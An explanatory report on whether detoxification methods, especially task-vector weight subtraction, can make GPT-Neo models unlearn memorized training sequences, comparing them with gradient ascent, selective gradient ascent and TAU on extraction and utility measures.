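# Using detoxification methods to make language models unlearn memorized text

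## What are detoxification and the unlearning of memorized text?

Detoxification methods make a language model less likely to produce toxic text, such as insults and hateful remarks about groups of people. Researchers call this debiasing when the target is stereotyped text. Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model that has finished training. This report covers the unlearning of memorized sequences, which are passages of training text that a model can reproduce word for word or nearly so, such as a page of a copyrighted novel or somebody's contact details. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, memorized one private person's name, e-mail address, phone number, fax number and street address, according to Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022).

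Retraining a model from scratch on cleaned data would be the thorough remedy for either problem, but it is rarely practical because it takes so much computation. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) estimate that retraining would take about 900 days on one A100 graphics processor, while a few corrective updates to the finished model would take roughly a thousandth of a day. Much of the work on toxicity starts from finished models for the same reason, so a method built to reduce toxicity might also make a model unlearn a memorized passage.

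### Prediction, loss and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in the models below) and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token each time, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the output varies from run to run.

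Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. For a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ and weights $\theta$, the training loss is

$$L(\theta, x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A true next token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Gradient descent computes which small change in the weights lowers the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Pretraining does this on an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of text that somebody has picked for a purpose.

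Unlearning experiments divide text into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Utility is how well the model still performs on everything outside the forget set. A common measure of utility is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text (lower is better).

### Measuring toxicity

Researchers estimate toxicity with a classifier because no list of sentences could define it. Later studies follow the method of *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text as prompts, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored every continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share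 of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. If the highest scores for two prompts are 0.8 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity is 0.55 and toxicity probability is 50%. GPT-2's toxicity probability was 88% for toxic prompts and 48% for harmless ones.

The classifier's errors affect these numbers. Gehman and colleagues warn that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity and in African American English. Perspective API will also shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) already uses a different classifier, Detoxify, for its main results, but keeps the 25 continuations and the 0.5 cut-off. Toxicity figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

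### Measuring memorization

Memorization can be defined without a classifier. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee et al., 2022) defines a string as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain a $k$-token prefix followed by that string, and the model outputs the string when prompted with the prefix under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces the number when prompted with the first four words, the number is extractable. Extraction means getting a model to output such text.

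Four scores recur in the experiments on unlearning. The six-word sentence "The red kettle sings at dawn" can illustrate most of them, if each word counts as one token.

The exact memorization score (some papers call it memorization accuracy) is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the true preceding tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\}$$

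The evaluator supplies "The" and checks whether "red" is the top prediction, then supplies "The red" and checks for "kettle", and so on. If four out of five predictions are correct, the score is 80%. A wrong prediction does not affect the next one, because the evaluator always supplies the true text.

Extraction likelihood, which Jang and colleagues introduced, lets the model write on from its own output. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The score takes every opening of the sequence in turn, has the model generate the rest, and averages the share of generated n-grams that also occur in the true remainder:

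$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\geq t}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the text that the model generates from the opening. Suppose $n = 2$ and the model continues the opening "The red" with "kettle sings at noon". Two of the output's three word pairs occur in the original, so this opening contributes two thirds. Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10, so only a run of ten matching tokens counts.

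The exact extraction rate is stricter. In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) give the model a 50-token prefix and count a success only if all of the next 50 tokens match. If a model completes four out of ten passages perfectly and gets 49 of the 50 tokens right in a fifth, the rate is still 40%.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning, measures verbatim memorization with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the true continuation is "kettle sings at dawn" and the model writes "kettle loudly sings at dawn", the longest common series has four tokens. That is four fifths of the output and all of the original, and the score is the harmonic mean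 of those two shares, 0.89. Under the exact extraction rate, the same output would count as a failure to extract.

None of these scores needs to fall to zero, because a model can guess some text it never trained on. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of passages from a corpus it had not trained on, and it completed about 6% of them exactly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A model of similar size trained on the corpus completed 40%. In the news part of MUSE, the model trained on the articles scored 58.4 for verbatim memorization, and one never trained on them scored 20.8.

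Short matches are especially weak evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text. The model reproduced 7.54% of 10-token endings from its training data, but also about 1.8% of endings from text written after its training cutoff, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. These results are a good reason to prefer long endings and to compare an unlearned passage with text that was absent from training.

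A low score can also be misleading. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that text placed before the prefix also changes the result, much more when the prefix is short than when it is long. A single greedy output can also miss text that repeated sampling would extract. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports a rate of 1.3% with greedy output and 9.04% with repeated sampling for one model on a set of e-mails.

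### The Training Data Extraction Challenge set

Many unlearning experiments take their forget sets from the data that Google Research released for its extraction contest. The training portion contains 15,000 sequences from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, code and other text. Each sequence has a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and 100 earlier tokens are also available, for a total of 200. GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models, was also trained on the Pile, and its versions with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters appear throughout this literature.

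Google Research chose sequences whose suffix the model generates exactly when given a prefix of some length, and whose 50-token prefix has only one continuation in the Pile. Ozdayi and colleagues measured exact extraction rates of 16.9% for GPT-Neo 125M and 45.0% for GPT-Neo 1.3B on random samples from this set. GPT-2 models of similar size, which were not trained on the Pile, reached 0.4% and 1.9%. So the sequences are memorized, though the standard 50-token test misses more than half of them in the 1.3B model. Because the set was selected for being easy to extract, results on it describe strongly memorized passages and are weak evidence about average training data.

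### Gradient ascent and its stopping rule

A dedicated unlearning method is one that its designers made for removing the effect of chosen training data. The first standard one for memorized text was gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues proposed. It uses the training loss given above and reverses the direction of the update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x), \qquad x \in \text{forget set}$$

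where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step makes the true next tokens of the forget set less probable. No other data are necessary.

Gradient ascent can increase the loss without limit, so choosing when to stop is part of the method. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, stress that it has no target to converge on and ruins the model if it runs too long. At the strongest of their three settings on GPT-Neo 125M, extraction likelihood (with $n = 3$) fell to zero, but a measure of repetition in the model's writing rose from 0.035 to 0.990, and the model had more or less stopped producing language.

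Jang and colleagues measured extraction likelihood and the exact memorization score on 10,000 sequences from a part of the Pile that GPT-Neo had not trained on. They stopped unlearning once the forget set's averages on both scores were at or below those levels. The thresholds for extraction likelihood and exact memorization are 4.99% and 29.94% for GPT-Neo 125M, and 5.68% and 33.27% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The exact memorization thresholds mean that these models correctly predict about three in ten tokens of text that is new to them, and a passage counts as forgotten when it is no more predictable than that.

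The table gives their results for unlearning 32 sequences from the Challenge set at once, averaged over five random draws. The dialogue score measures overlap with reference replies on four conversation tasks.

| Model | Extraction likelihood, before → after | Exact memorization score, before → after | Dialogue score, before → after | Passes over the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
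| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

All three models met the rule, but unlearning ruined the smallest model's dialogue and only slightly harmed the largest model. Unlearning 128 sequences at once damaged models of every size, while unlearning the same 128 in four groups of 32, one after another, did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the kind of text. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model unlearned eight sequences at a time, its average accuracy on nine classification tests fell by 0.4 percentage points for e-mails from the Enron corpus and by 4.5 points for patent backgrounds.

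Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) keep the same thresholds for exact memorization but drop the condition on extraction likelihood in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, the main direct test of a detoxification method on memorized sequences. They also point out that any rule based on an average can miss sequences far from it. After gradient ascent on 32 sequences had brought the average to the required 33%, five sequences still scored above 60% and eight had dropped below 10%. The five remain open to extraction. The eight are also a problem because the model predicts them abnormally badly, which makes them stand out, and an attacker with access to the weights can exploit that. They therefore count sequences that end at or below 15%, or at or above 60%, as still extractable.

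### A broad property and an exact string

There are decent reasons to expect detoxification methods to work for unlearning memorized text. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou call detoxification and unlearning "very similar tasks". Both start from a trained model and a collection of unwanted text, and both aim to make that text less likely without disturbing the rest. Several of the methods that Lu and colleagues compare fine-tune a model on toxic text, then use its difference from the original to push the original in the opposite direction. This procedure doesn't depend on the text being toxic, so a forget set could take its place. Gehman and colleagues also discussed detoxification in terms of forgetting. Further training on non-toxic text had cut GPT-2's toxicity probability after harmless prompts from 48% to 23%, and they suggested that the remainder might be toxicity the model had memorized.

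One argument against using detoxification methods to unlearn memorized text is that toxicity is a broad property shared by countless sentences, while a memorized passage is one exact string. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of the documents in one web corpus and 4.3% in another were toxic, or about 170,000 and 340,000 documents, given about eight million in each corpus. A detoxification method has to generalize from a sample of toxic text to insults that aren't in the sample. Unlearning a passage should avoid such generalization, because the passage consists of ordinary words in ordinary grammar, and the model needs both everywhere else. Making a slur less likely in every context is a success, but doing the same to every word of a news paragraph would wreck the model.

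The two tasks also have different goals. In detoxification, lower toxicity is always better, and any harmless continuation is acceptable. In unlearning, the goal is for a memorized passage to score the same on measures of memorization as text the model has never seen, and scoring below that level is also a failure. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou acknowledge some of this difference when they sort earlier work, placing bias and toxicity among "higher-level semantics", apart from memorized text.

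Lee and colleagues note that gradient ascent, an unlearning method, worked on memorized Enron e-mails with little damage to the model. When other researchers used it on a collection of highly toxic comments, they found that it badly harmed the model's general abilities. The experiments also differed in other ways, which limits the comparison, but the results show that success on one task does not guarantee success on the other.

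The detoxification methods that might also work for unlearning memorized text fall into four families: subtracting the weight change learned from unwanted text, controlling which tokens are chosen during generation, training with rewards or preferences, and editing directions or neurons inside the model.

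## How does subtracting weight changes reduce toxicity, and how is it aimed at memorized text?

Weight subtraction makes a language model less toxic by way of a more toxic copy. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method, which papers also call negation or task arithmetic. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted text, which takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{ft}}$.
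2. Compute the task vector $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta$, which has one entry for every weight.
3. Subtract a multiple of it from the original weights: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$.

The subtraction coefficient λ sets how far the weights move. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.53 during fine-tuning, its entry in τ is 0.03, and subtracting half of that (λ = 0.5) from the original weight gives 0.485. Trying another λ requires no further training. The finished model is the same size as the original and needs no more compute to run.

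### The original test on toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on comments with toxicity ratings above 0.8 from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. They made five passes over the data, then tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. To measure toxicity, they had each model write 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and counted how many the Detoxify classifier flagged. To measure utility, they computed perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large.

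| Version of the model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Weight subtraction | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector as long as τ | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction cut the number of toxic texts from 48 in a thousand to 8. The random vector changed nothing, so the effect depends on the direction of τ, not just the size of the change. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, although the gap between 18 toxic texts and 8 is not huge, and all the texts came from one opening. Subtraction helped smaller models less, cutting the share of toxic texts from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small.

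Perplexity rose only slightly, partly because Ilharco and colleagues reported results for the largest λ that kept it within 0.5 points of the original. The more informative result is that toxicity could fall sixfold within that limit.

Gradient ascent seems to have had no such protection. In parallel experiments on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues ran it with the same settings as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Jang and colleagues stop as soon as the text is no more predictable than unseen text. The image experiments also included a fairer comparison, which used weights partway between those of the original model and those of the model damaged by ascent. This removed most of the damage and balanced forgetting and utility better than subtraction did. The perplexity above 10¹⁰ is therefore weak evidence that subtraction is generally the better method.

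### Replacing the toxic comments with a forget set

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou apply the method to memorized text by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set, which consists of sequences from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, and subtracting the resulting task vector. They say nobody had previously investigated the method for unlearning in language models.

There is a close mathematical link to gradient ascent. Suppose that fine-tuning consists of a single step of plain gradient descent, with step size η, on the whole forget set $D_f$. Then

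$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, D_f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, D_f).$$

Subtracting λτ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, D_f),$$

which is one step of gradient ascent with step size λη. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove the identity for τ, which holds after one pass over the data if the pass consists of a single update. In this simplest case, the detoxification method and the standard dedicated unlearning method are the same method. If their results differ in practice, the cause has to be the later steps, the optimizer, or the rules for choosing λ and for stopping.

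### Why longer runs differ

Fine-tuning normally takes many steps. After $k$ steps of plain gradient descent, the task vector is the sum of all the updates:

$$\tau = -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_j, D_f)$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the weights after $j$ steps of learning the forget set. Gradient ascent also adds up gradients, but it computes them at the weights of a model that is losing the forget set. The two sums start with the same term and then drift apart.

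The gap between subtraction and gradient ascent is small when the steps are small. With two steps of training, subtraction with λ = 1 ends at $\theta + 2\eta g - \eta^2 Hg$, while two steps of ascent end at $\theta + 2\eta g + \eta^2 Hg$, up to terms in η³. Here $g$ is the gradient at the start and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The difference depends on the square of the step size and on the curvature of the loss, in line with the general result of Zhou and colleagues for task vectors. They also found, on image benchmarks, that the gradients from the first five passes pointed in much the same direction as the first one. This gives some reason to expect τ to keep roughly the direction of the first gradient even in a longer run, though image tasks that a model has yet to learn may be a poor guide to text it already knows.

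The two sums differ much more in length. Subtraction builds its vector while the loss on the forget set falls towards zero, so later steps add less and less. Ascent raises the loss, which has no upper limit, and its gradient does not shrink as the model forgets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model can therefore move away from its starting point at a steady rate for as long as training continues. They call the resulting breakdown catastrophic collapse.

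The extra steps in gradient ascent also give more and more weight to tokens that the model has already unlearned. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found this in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* when they analysed ascent on Llama-2-7B using TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, and they hold it mainly responsible for the damage to everything else. Subtraction avoids this escalation because the length of τ is fixed before the subtraction starts, although a large λ can still wreck the model.

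### Why text the model already knows is difficult

The same fading of the gradient creates a problem for memorized text. GPT-2 Large wrote toxic text only 4.8% of the time, so it had a lot to learn from toxic comments, and fine-tuning on them raised the rate to 57%. But a model that has memorized a passage already predicts nearly every token of it, so it has very little left to learn from further training on that passage. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou therefore doubt that this training reproduces the weight changes by which the model first memorized the passage. They hypothesize that if memorization is already very high, the task vector may be too small to use for unlearning.

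The loss function shows why this is plausible. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct token and $p$ the probability that the model gives it. The loss on that token is $-\log p$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p).$$

The gradient on the correct token's logit thus has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and only 0.01 when p = 0.99. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) points out that gradient ascent, which uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, also starts slowly on text the model knows well.

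But unlike subtraction, gradient ascent speeds up as it goes. The table shows this for an artificial case in which training changes only the correct token's logit, using plain gradient steps of size 1. For subtraction, the steps are those of the fine-tuning run that produces τ.

| Probability at the start | Number of steps | After subtraction, λ = 1 | After subtraction, λ = 3 | After gradient ascent |
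|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| 0.99 | 120 | 0.978 | 0.902 | below 0.00001 |

At a starting probability of 0.99, twenty steps of either method have almost no effect. After 120 steps, ascent has destroyed the prediction, while subtraction has barely changed it unless λ is large. A real model shares its weights among all tokens, so the numbers would differ, but ascent would still tend to overshoot and subtraction to fall short.

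Subtraction can also miss the memorized part of a passage. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to most tokens of a sentence and 0.10 to one unusual name it has not memorized. The name contributes a gradient of size 0.90 on its logit, ninety times as much as each of the other tokens, so the task vector would largely describe how to learn the name. The same applies to whole sequences, and Bărbulescu and Triantafillou expect subtraction to fail to unlearn the most strongly memorized members of a forget set.

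Ilharco and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in image classifiers. The more accuracy a model gained from fine-tuning on a task, the more it lost when they subtracted the task vector. They describe it as a limitation of the method that behaviour a model already shows strongly is harder to subtract. Before any unlearning, GPT-Neo 1.3B correctly predicts about 92% of the tokens in Challenge sequences, so fine-tuning could raise its accuracy by at most about eight percentage points.

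Measurements on memorized text support part of the argument. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized with 50 that it had not, and found larger gradients for the second group. However, the gradients of memorized paragraphs were more concentrated in the model's lower layers. Stoehr and colleagues then changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, using an objective that raised the loss on memorized paragraphs while preserving the model's other predictions. Ten steps unlearned the paragraphs at least as well as changing every weight, while changing a random 0.1% of weights did not work. So a small gradient can still help show where a passage is stored.

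The 1 − p argument and the one-step equivalence are exact only for plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning, including that of Ilharco and colleagues, uses Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny but consistent gradient can still produce a full-sized step. The task vector for a memorized passage therefore need not be short. Its direction matters more than its length, because the vector may mostly reflect noise and the few tokens that the model still gets wrong.

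One simple response to a weak vector is to subtract more of it. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou searched for a coefficient that would bring average memorization down to the level of unseen text and settled on λ = 3, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Ilharco and colleagues had used no λ above 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With λ = 3, plain subtraction came close to the target, so the vector is not always too small to use. But tripling λ also triples whatever in the vector has nothing to do with the passage. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes subtraction as effective in theory when the unwanted task is irrelevant to the retained tasks or contradicts them, but ordinary prose from a memorized page does neither. More recently, *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to control the subtraction separately for each weight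 and reports better results than training-based methods on the harder TOFU tasks.

### Selective gradient ascent and TAU

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's other response is to weaken the memorization before building the task vector. For this they use selective gradient ascent (SGA), which is also an unlearning method in its own right. It gives each sequence its own treatment, because ordinary gradient ascent pushes on every sequence until the average is low enough, including those that the model has already forgotten. SGA works as follows:

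1. Compute the exact memorization score of every sequence in the forget set, and select those above 70%.
2. Run one pass of gradient ascent on the selected sequences only.
3. Score the whole forget set again and make a new selection. Repeat until no sequence is above 70%.
4. If the average is still higher than for unseen text, run ascent on the single most memorized sequence. Score everything again after each pass, pick the new highest, and continue until the average reaches that level.

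Suppose four sequences have scores of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%. SGA starts with only the first two. Once both are at 70% or below, it works on whichever sequence currently has the highest score. It may never need to work on the 40% sequence directly, whereas ordinary ascent would have lowered that sequence's score from the start, perhaps so far that the sequence would stand out.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou score the whole set of sequences again after each pass, rather than unlearning the sequences one after another. They argue that sequences can share runs of words, so unlearning one changes the scores of others and the order matters. Testing every order would soon become impossible as the set grows.

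Task Arithmetic for Unlearning (TAU) combines SGA with weight subtraction:

1. Run SGA until the average exact memorization score falls to 50%. Call the resulting weights $\theta_{\text{sga}}$.
2. Fine-tune a copy of this weakened model on the forget set, so that the copy starts to relearn the text.
3. Subtract the change from the weakened model: $\theta_u = \theta_{\text{sga}} - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{sga}})$, with λ = 1.

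The SGA stage is meant to lower the average score, so that the copy has something left to learn, and to even out the scores, so that a few strongly memorized sequences do not drop out of the task vector. The 1 − p argument suggests that both should help. Consistent with this, λ = 1 was enough after SGA, whereas plain subtraction had needed λ = 3.

TAU is only partly a detoxification method, because gradient ascent does more than half of the unlearning before any subtraction takes place. In the tests with 16 sequences, GPT-Neo 1.3B started at an average of about 94% and had to reach roughly 33%. Gradient ascent brought it down to 50%, nearly three quarters of the way. GPT-Neo 125M started at about 80% and had to reach 30%, so gradient ascent covered about three fifths of the drop. Plain subtraction is therefore the cleaner test of whether a detoxification method can unlearn memorized text.

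## Does weight subtraction match dedicated unlearning methods on extractable sequences?

On easily extracted sequences, weight subtraction preserves more of a small model's writing ability than gradient ascent does, but less of a large model's. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou found this when they ran plain subtraction, gradient ascent, SGA and TAU on the same sequences in GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Subtraction also left fewer sequences extractable than gradient ascent did in all their tests. Later dedicated methods have done better than both subtraction and gradient ascent in the smallest model.

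### The test on GPT-Neo

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou drew forget sets of 8 to 512 sequences from the Challenge data. For their main comparison, they used five sets of 16, ran every method on each set separately, and averaged the results. They ended a run when the average exact memorization score fell to the level of unseen text or the method stopped making progress.

They measured utility on four dialogue tasks (Wizard of Wikipedia, Wizard of the Internet, Blended Skill Talk and Empathetic Dialogues) and nine classification tests of common sense and scientific reasoning, such as ARC and HellaSwag. In the dialogue tasks, an F1 score measured how much each of the model's replies overlapped with a reference reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. If a reply of ten words and a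 reference of five have four words in common, the shares are 40% and 80%, and F1 is 53%. Even a model that has not undergone unlearning scores low, because a good reply can use different words from the reference.

| Model | Method | Dialogue F1 | Classification accuracy | Extractable sequences (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | None (original) | 10.27 | 44.4% | 13.8 |
| 125M | Gradient ascent | 2.28 | 40.3% | 5.0 |
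| 125M | SGA | 1.86 | 41.7% | 1.8 |
| 125M | Subtraction | 7.18 | 39.5% | 2.2 |
| 125M | TAU | 7.37 | 43.7% | 3.4 |
| 1.3B | None (original) | 12.86 | 51.4% | 16.0 |
| 1.3B | Gradient ascent | 11.34 | 49.4% | 4.6 |
| 1.3B | SGA | 12.63 | 49.3% | 1.0 |
| 1.3B | Subtraction | 9.60 | 48.8% | 2.0 |
| 1.3B | TAU | 12.52 | 49.2% | 4.0 |
| 2.7B | None (original) | 11.23 | 56.9% | 16.0 |
| 2.7B | Gradient ascent | 10.99 | 56.3% | 7.0 |
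| 2.7B | SGA | 10.94 | 57.2% | 0.8 |
| 2.7B | Subtraction | 10.03 | 49.6% | 1.6 |
| 2.7B | TAU | 11.34 | 55.1% | 4.0 |

In the 125M model, subtraction kept 70% of the original dialogue score, while gradient ascent kept 22% and SGA 18%. TAU did slightly better than subtraction. In the two larger models, subtraction had the lowest dialogue score and accuracy of the four methods.

The methods finished at different levels of memorization. Subtraction ended within 2.5 percentage points of the target in all three models, but TAU missed it by 6.2 points in the 125M model. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou report only the distance from the target, not whether memorization ended above or below it. Some of TAU's dialogue score in that model may therefore come from incomplete unlearning, which makes subtraction's result there easier to trust.

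They also tried differentially private decoding, which leaves the weights unchanged and mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Dialogue F1 fell to between 6.2 and 6.5 in all three models, and 8.8 of the 16 sequences remained extractable from the smallest model.

### Why the order changes with model size

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou conclude that subtraction balances privacy and utility well in small models but fails above a billion parameters. In their dialogue scores, however, subtraction did not get worse as the models grew. With 16 sequences, it kept 70% of the original score at 125M parameters, 75% at 1.3B and 89% at 2.7B, while gradient ascent kept 22%, 88% and 98%. Gradient ascent overtook subtraction because it did far less damage to the larger models, which agrees with what Jang and colleagues had found about gradient ascent and model size.

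Classification accuracy supports their conclusion more directly. In the 2.7B model, subtraction lowered accuracy by 13.6 percentage points with 8 sequences, 7.4 with 16 and 12.9 with 32. Gradient ascent lowered it by 5.8, 0.7 and 3.0 points. After subtraction with 8 or 32 sequences, the 2.7B model was slightly less accurate than the untouched 125M model, which is a very large loss for unlearning a few pages of text. The losses do not rise steadily with the number of sequences, so the exact figures are probably noisy, but subtraction did much worse than gradient ascent each time.

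One likely reason is that the larger models had memorized more of the sequences. Before unlearning, the 2.7B model predicted about 95% of the tokens correctly and the 125M model about 80%. The larger model therefore had less of the text left to learn during fine-tuning, and more of its task vector may have been unrelated to the text. The hyperparameters may also have contributed. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou report one coefficient, λ = 3, and one learning rate for all three model sizes. Tuning them separately for each model might have reduced the damage.

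Subtraction's advantage in small models is also less secure than it appears in the table, because it depends on how one runs gradient ascent. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou repeated the test on the smallest model (125M) with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With 32 sequences, LoRA raised the dialogue score from 2.85 to 7.39 after gradient ascent and from 4.64 to 8.56 after SGA, both above the 5.76 that subtraction scored without LoRA. Subtraction with LoRA scored only 4.68. However, LoRA lowered accuracy by three to five points for every method, and the loss on the reference replies was still higher after gradient ascent with LoRA than after subtraction without it.

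### What the extractable count measures

The extractable count includes two kinds of failure, exact memorization scores that are still 60% or more and scores that have dropped to 15% or less. For a publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a novel, mainly the high scores matter, because a model given the opening words of a passage that scores 5% will not reproduce the rest.

The tables in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* do not separate low-scoring failures from high-scoring ones. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou plot the scores for only one run, gradient ascent on 32 sequences, and more of its failures had low scores than high ones. Gradient ascent may therefore leave fewer passages open to ordinary extraction than its failure counts suggest. The published totals do not show how many of subtraction's failures were low-scoring.

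Some unseen text is predictable enough to score above 60%, so a count of zero is not the right target either. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou chose both limits empirically and give no count for unseen text, so it is unclear how many of the remaining sequences would have fallen outside the limits even if the model had never trained on them.

The count also favours SGA, which picks sequences by their individual scores. Subtraction doesn't use these scores, so its results are rather impressive. In the 1.3B model, all 16 sequences were above 60% before unlearning, and on average 14 ended between the two limits. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou had expected subtraction to fail on strongly memorized sequences, but with λ = 3 it mostly did not.

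TAU left more extractable sequences than plain subtraction in every test, although its SGA stage should have evened out the scores. The gap was widest with 32 sequences in the 2.7B model, where TAU left 10.0, subtraction 3.2 and gradient ascent 11.6. TAU is a good choice for preserving dialogue but a poor one when every passage must be removed.

### Larger forget sets

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou also write that subtraction does not scale well to large forget sets. Results in their appendix support this for dialogue but contradict it for extractable sequences. Each cell in the table gives the dialogue F1, followed by the extractable count.

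| Sequences in the forget set | Gradient ascent | SGA | Subtraction | TAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (125M) | 5.16 / 2.4 | 3.24 / 0.2 | 7.23 / 1.0 | 5.02 / 3.2 |
| 32 (125M) | 2.85 / 9.0 | 4.64 / 3.2 | 5.76 / 5.0 | 6.67 / 6.2 |
| 256 (model not named) | 8.42 / 11.6 | 8.59 / 8.4 | 8.01 / 3.8 | 9.15 / 6.4 |
| 512 (model not named) | 9.02 / 9.4 | 9.17 / 6.6 | 7.08 / 4.6 | 8.48 / 10.8 |

With 256 and 512 sequences, subtraction had the lowest dialogue score of the four methods but also the lowest extractable count, below even SGA. At 512, it left 0.9% of the sequences extractable, compared with 1.8% for gradient ascent. At 256, it had a slightly lower dialogue score than gradient ascent, about the same accuracy, and a lower loss on the reference replies. The evidence against subtraction is clearer at 512, where it came last on all three measures of utility.

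Two results for the larger sets are odd. Subtraction left fewer extractable sequences out of 256 (3.8) than out of 32 in the 125M model (5.0), although there were eight times as many sequences to unlearn. Gradient ascent also seems to do far less damage with 256 sequences than with 32, whereas Jang and colleagues found that unlearning 128 at once harmed models of every size. The accuracies for the larger sets, between 42% and 45%, are closest to those of the 125M model, but if a different model was used, that would explain part of the oddity. It would be unwise to rely on these rows until somebody repeats the test.

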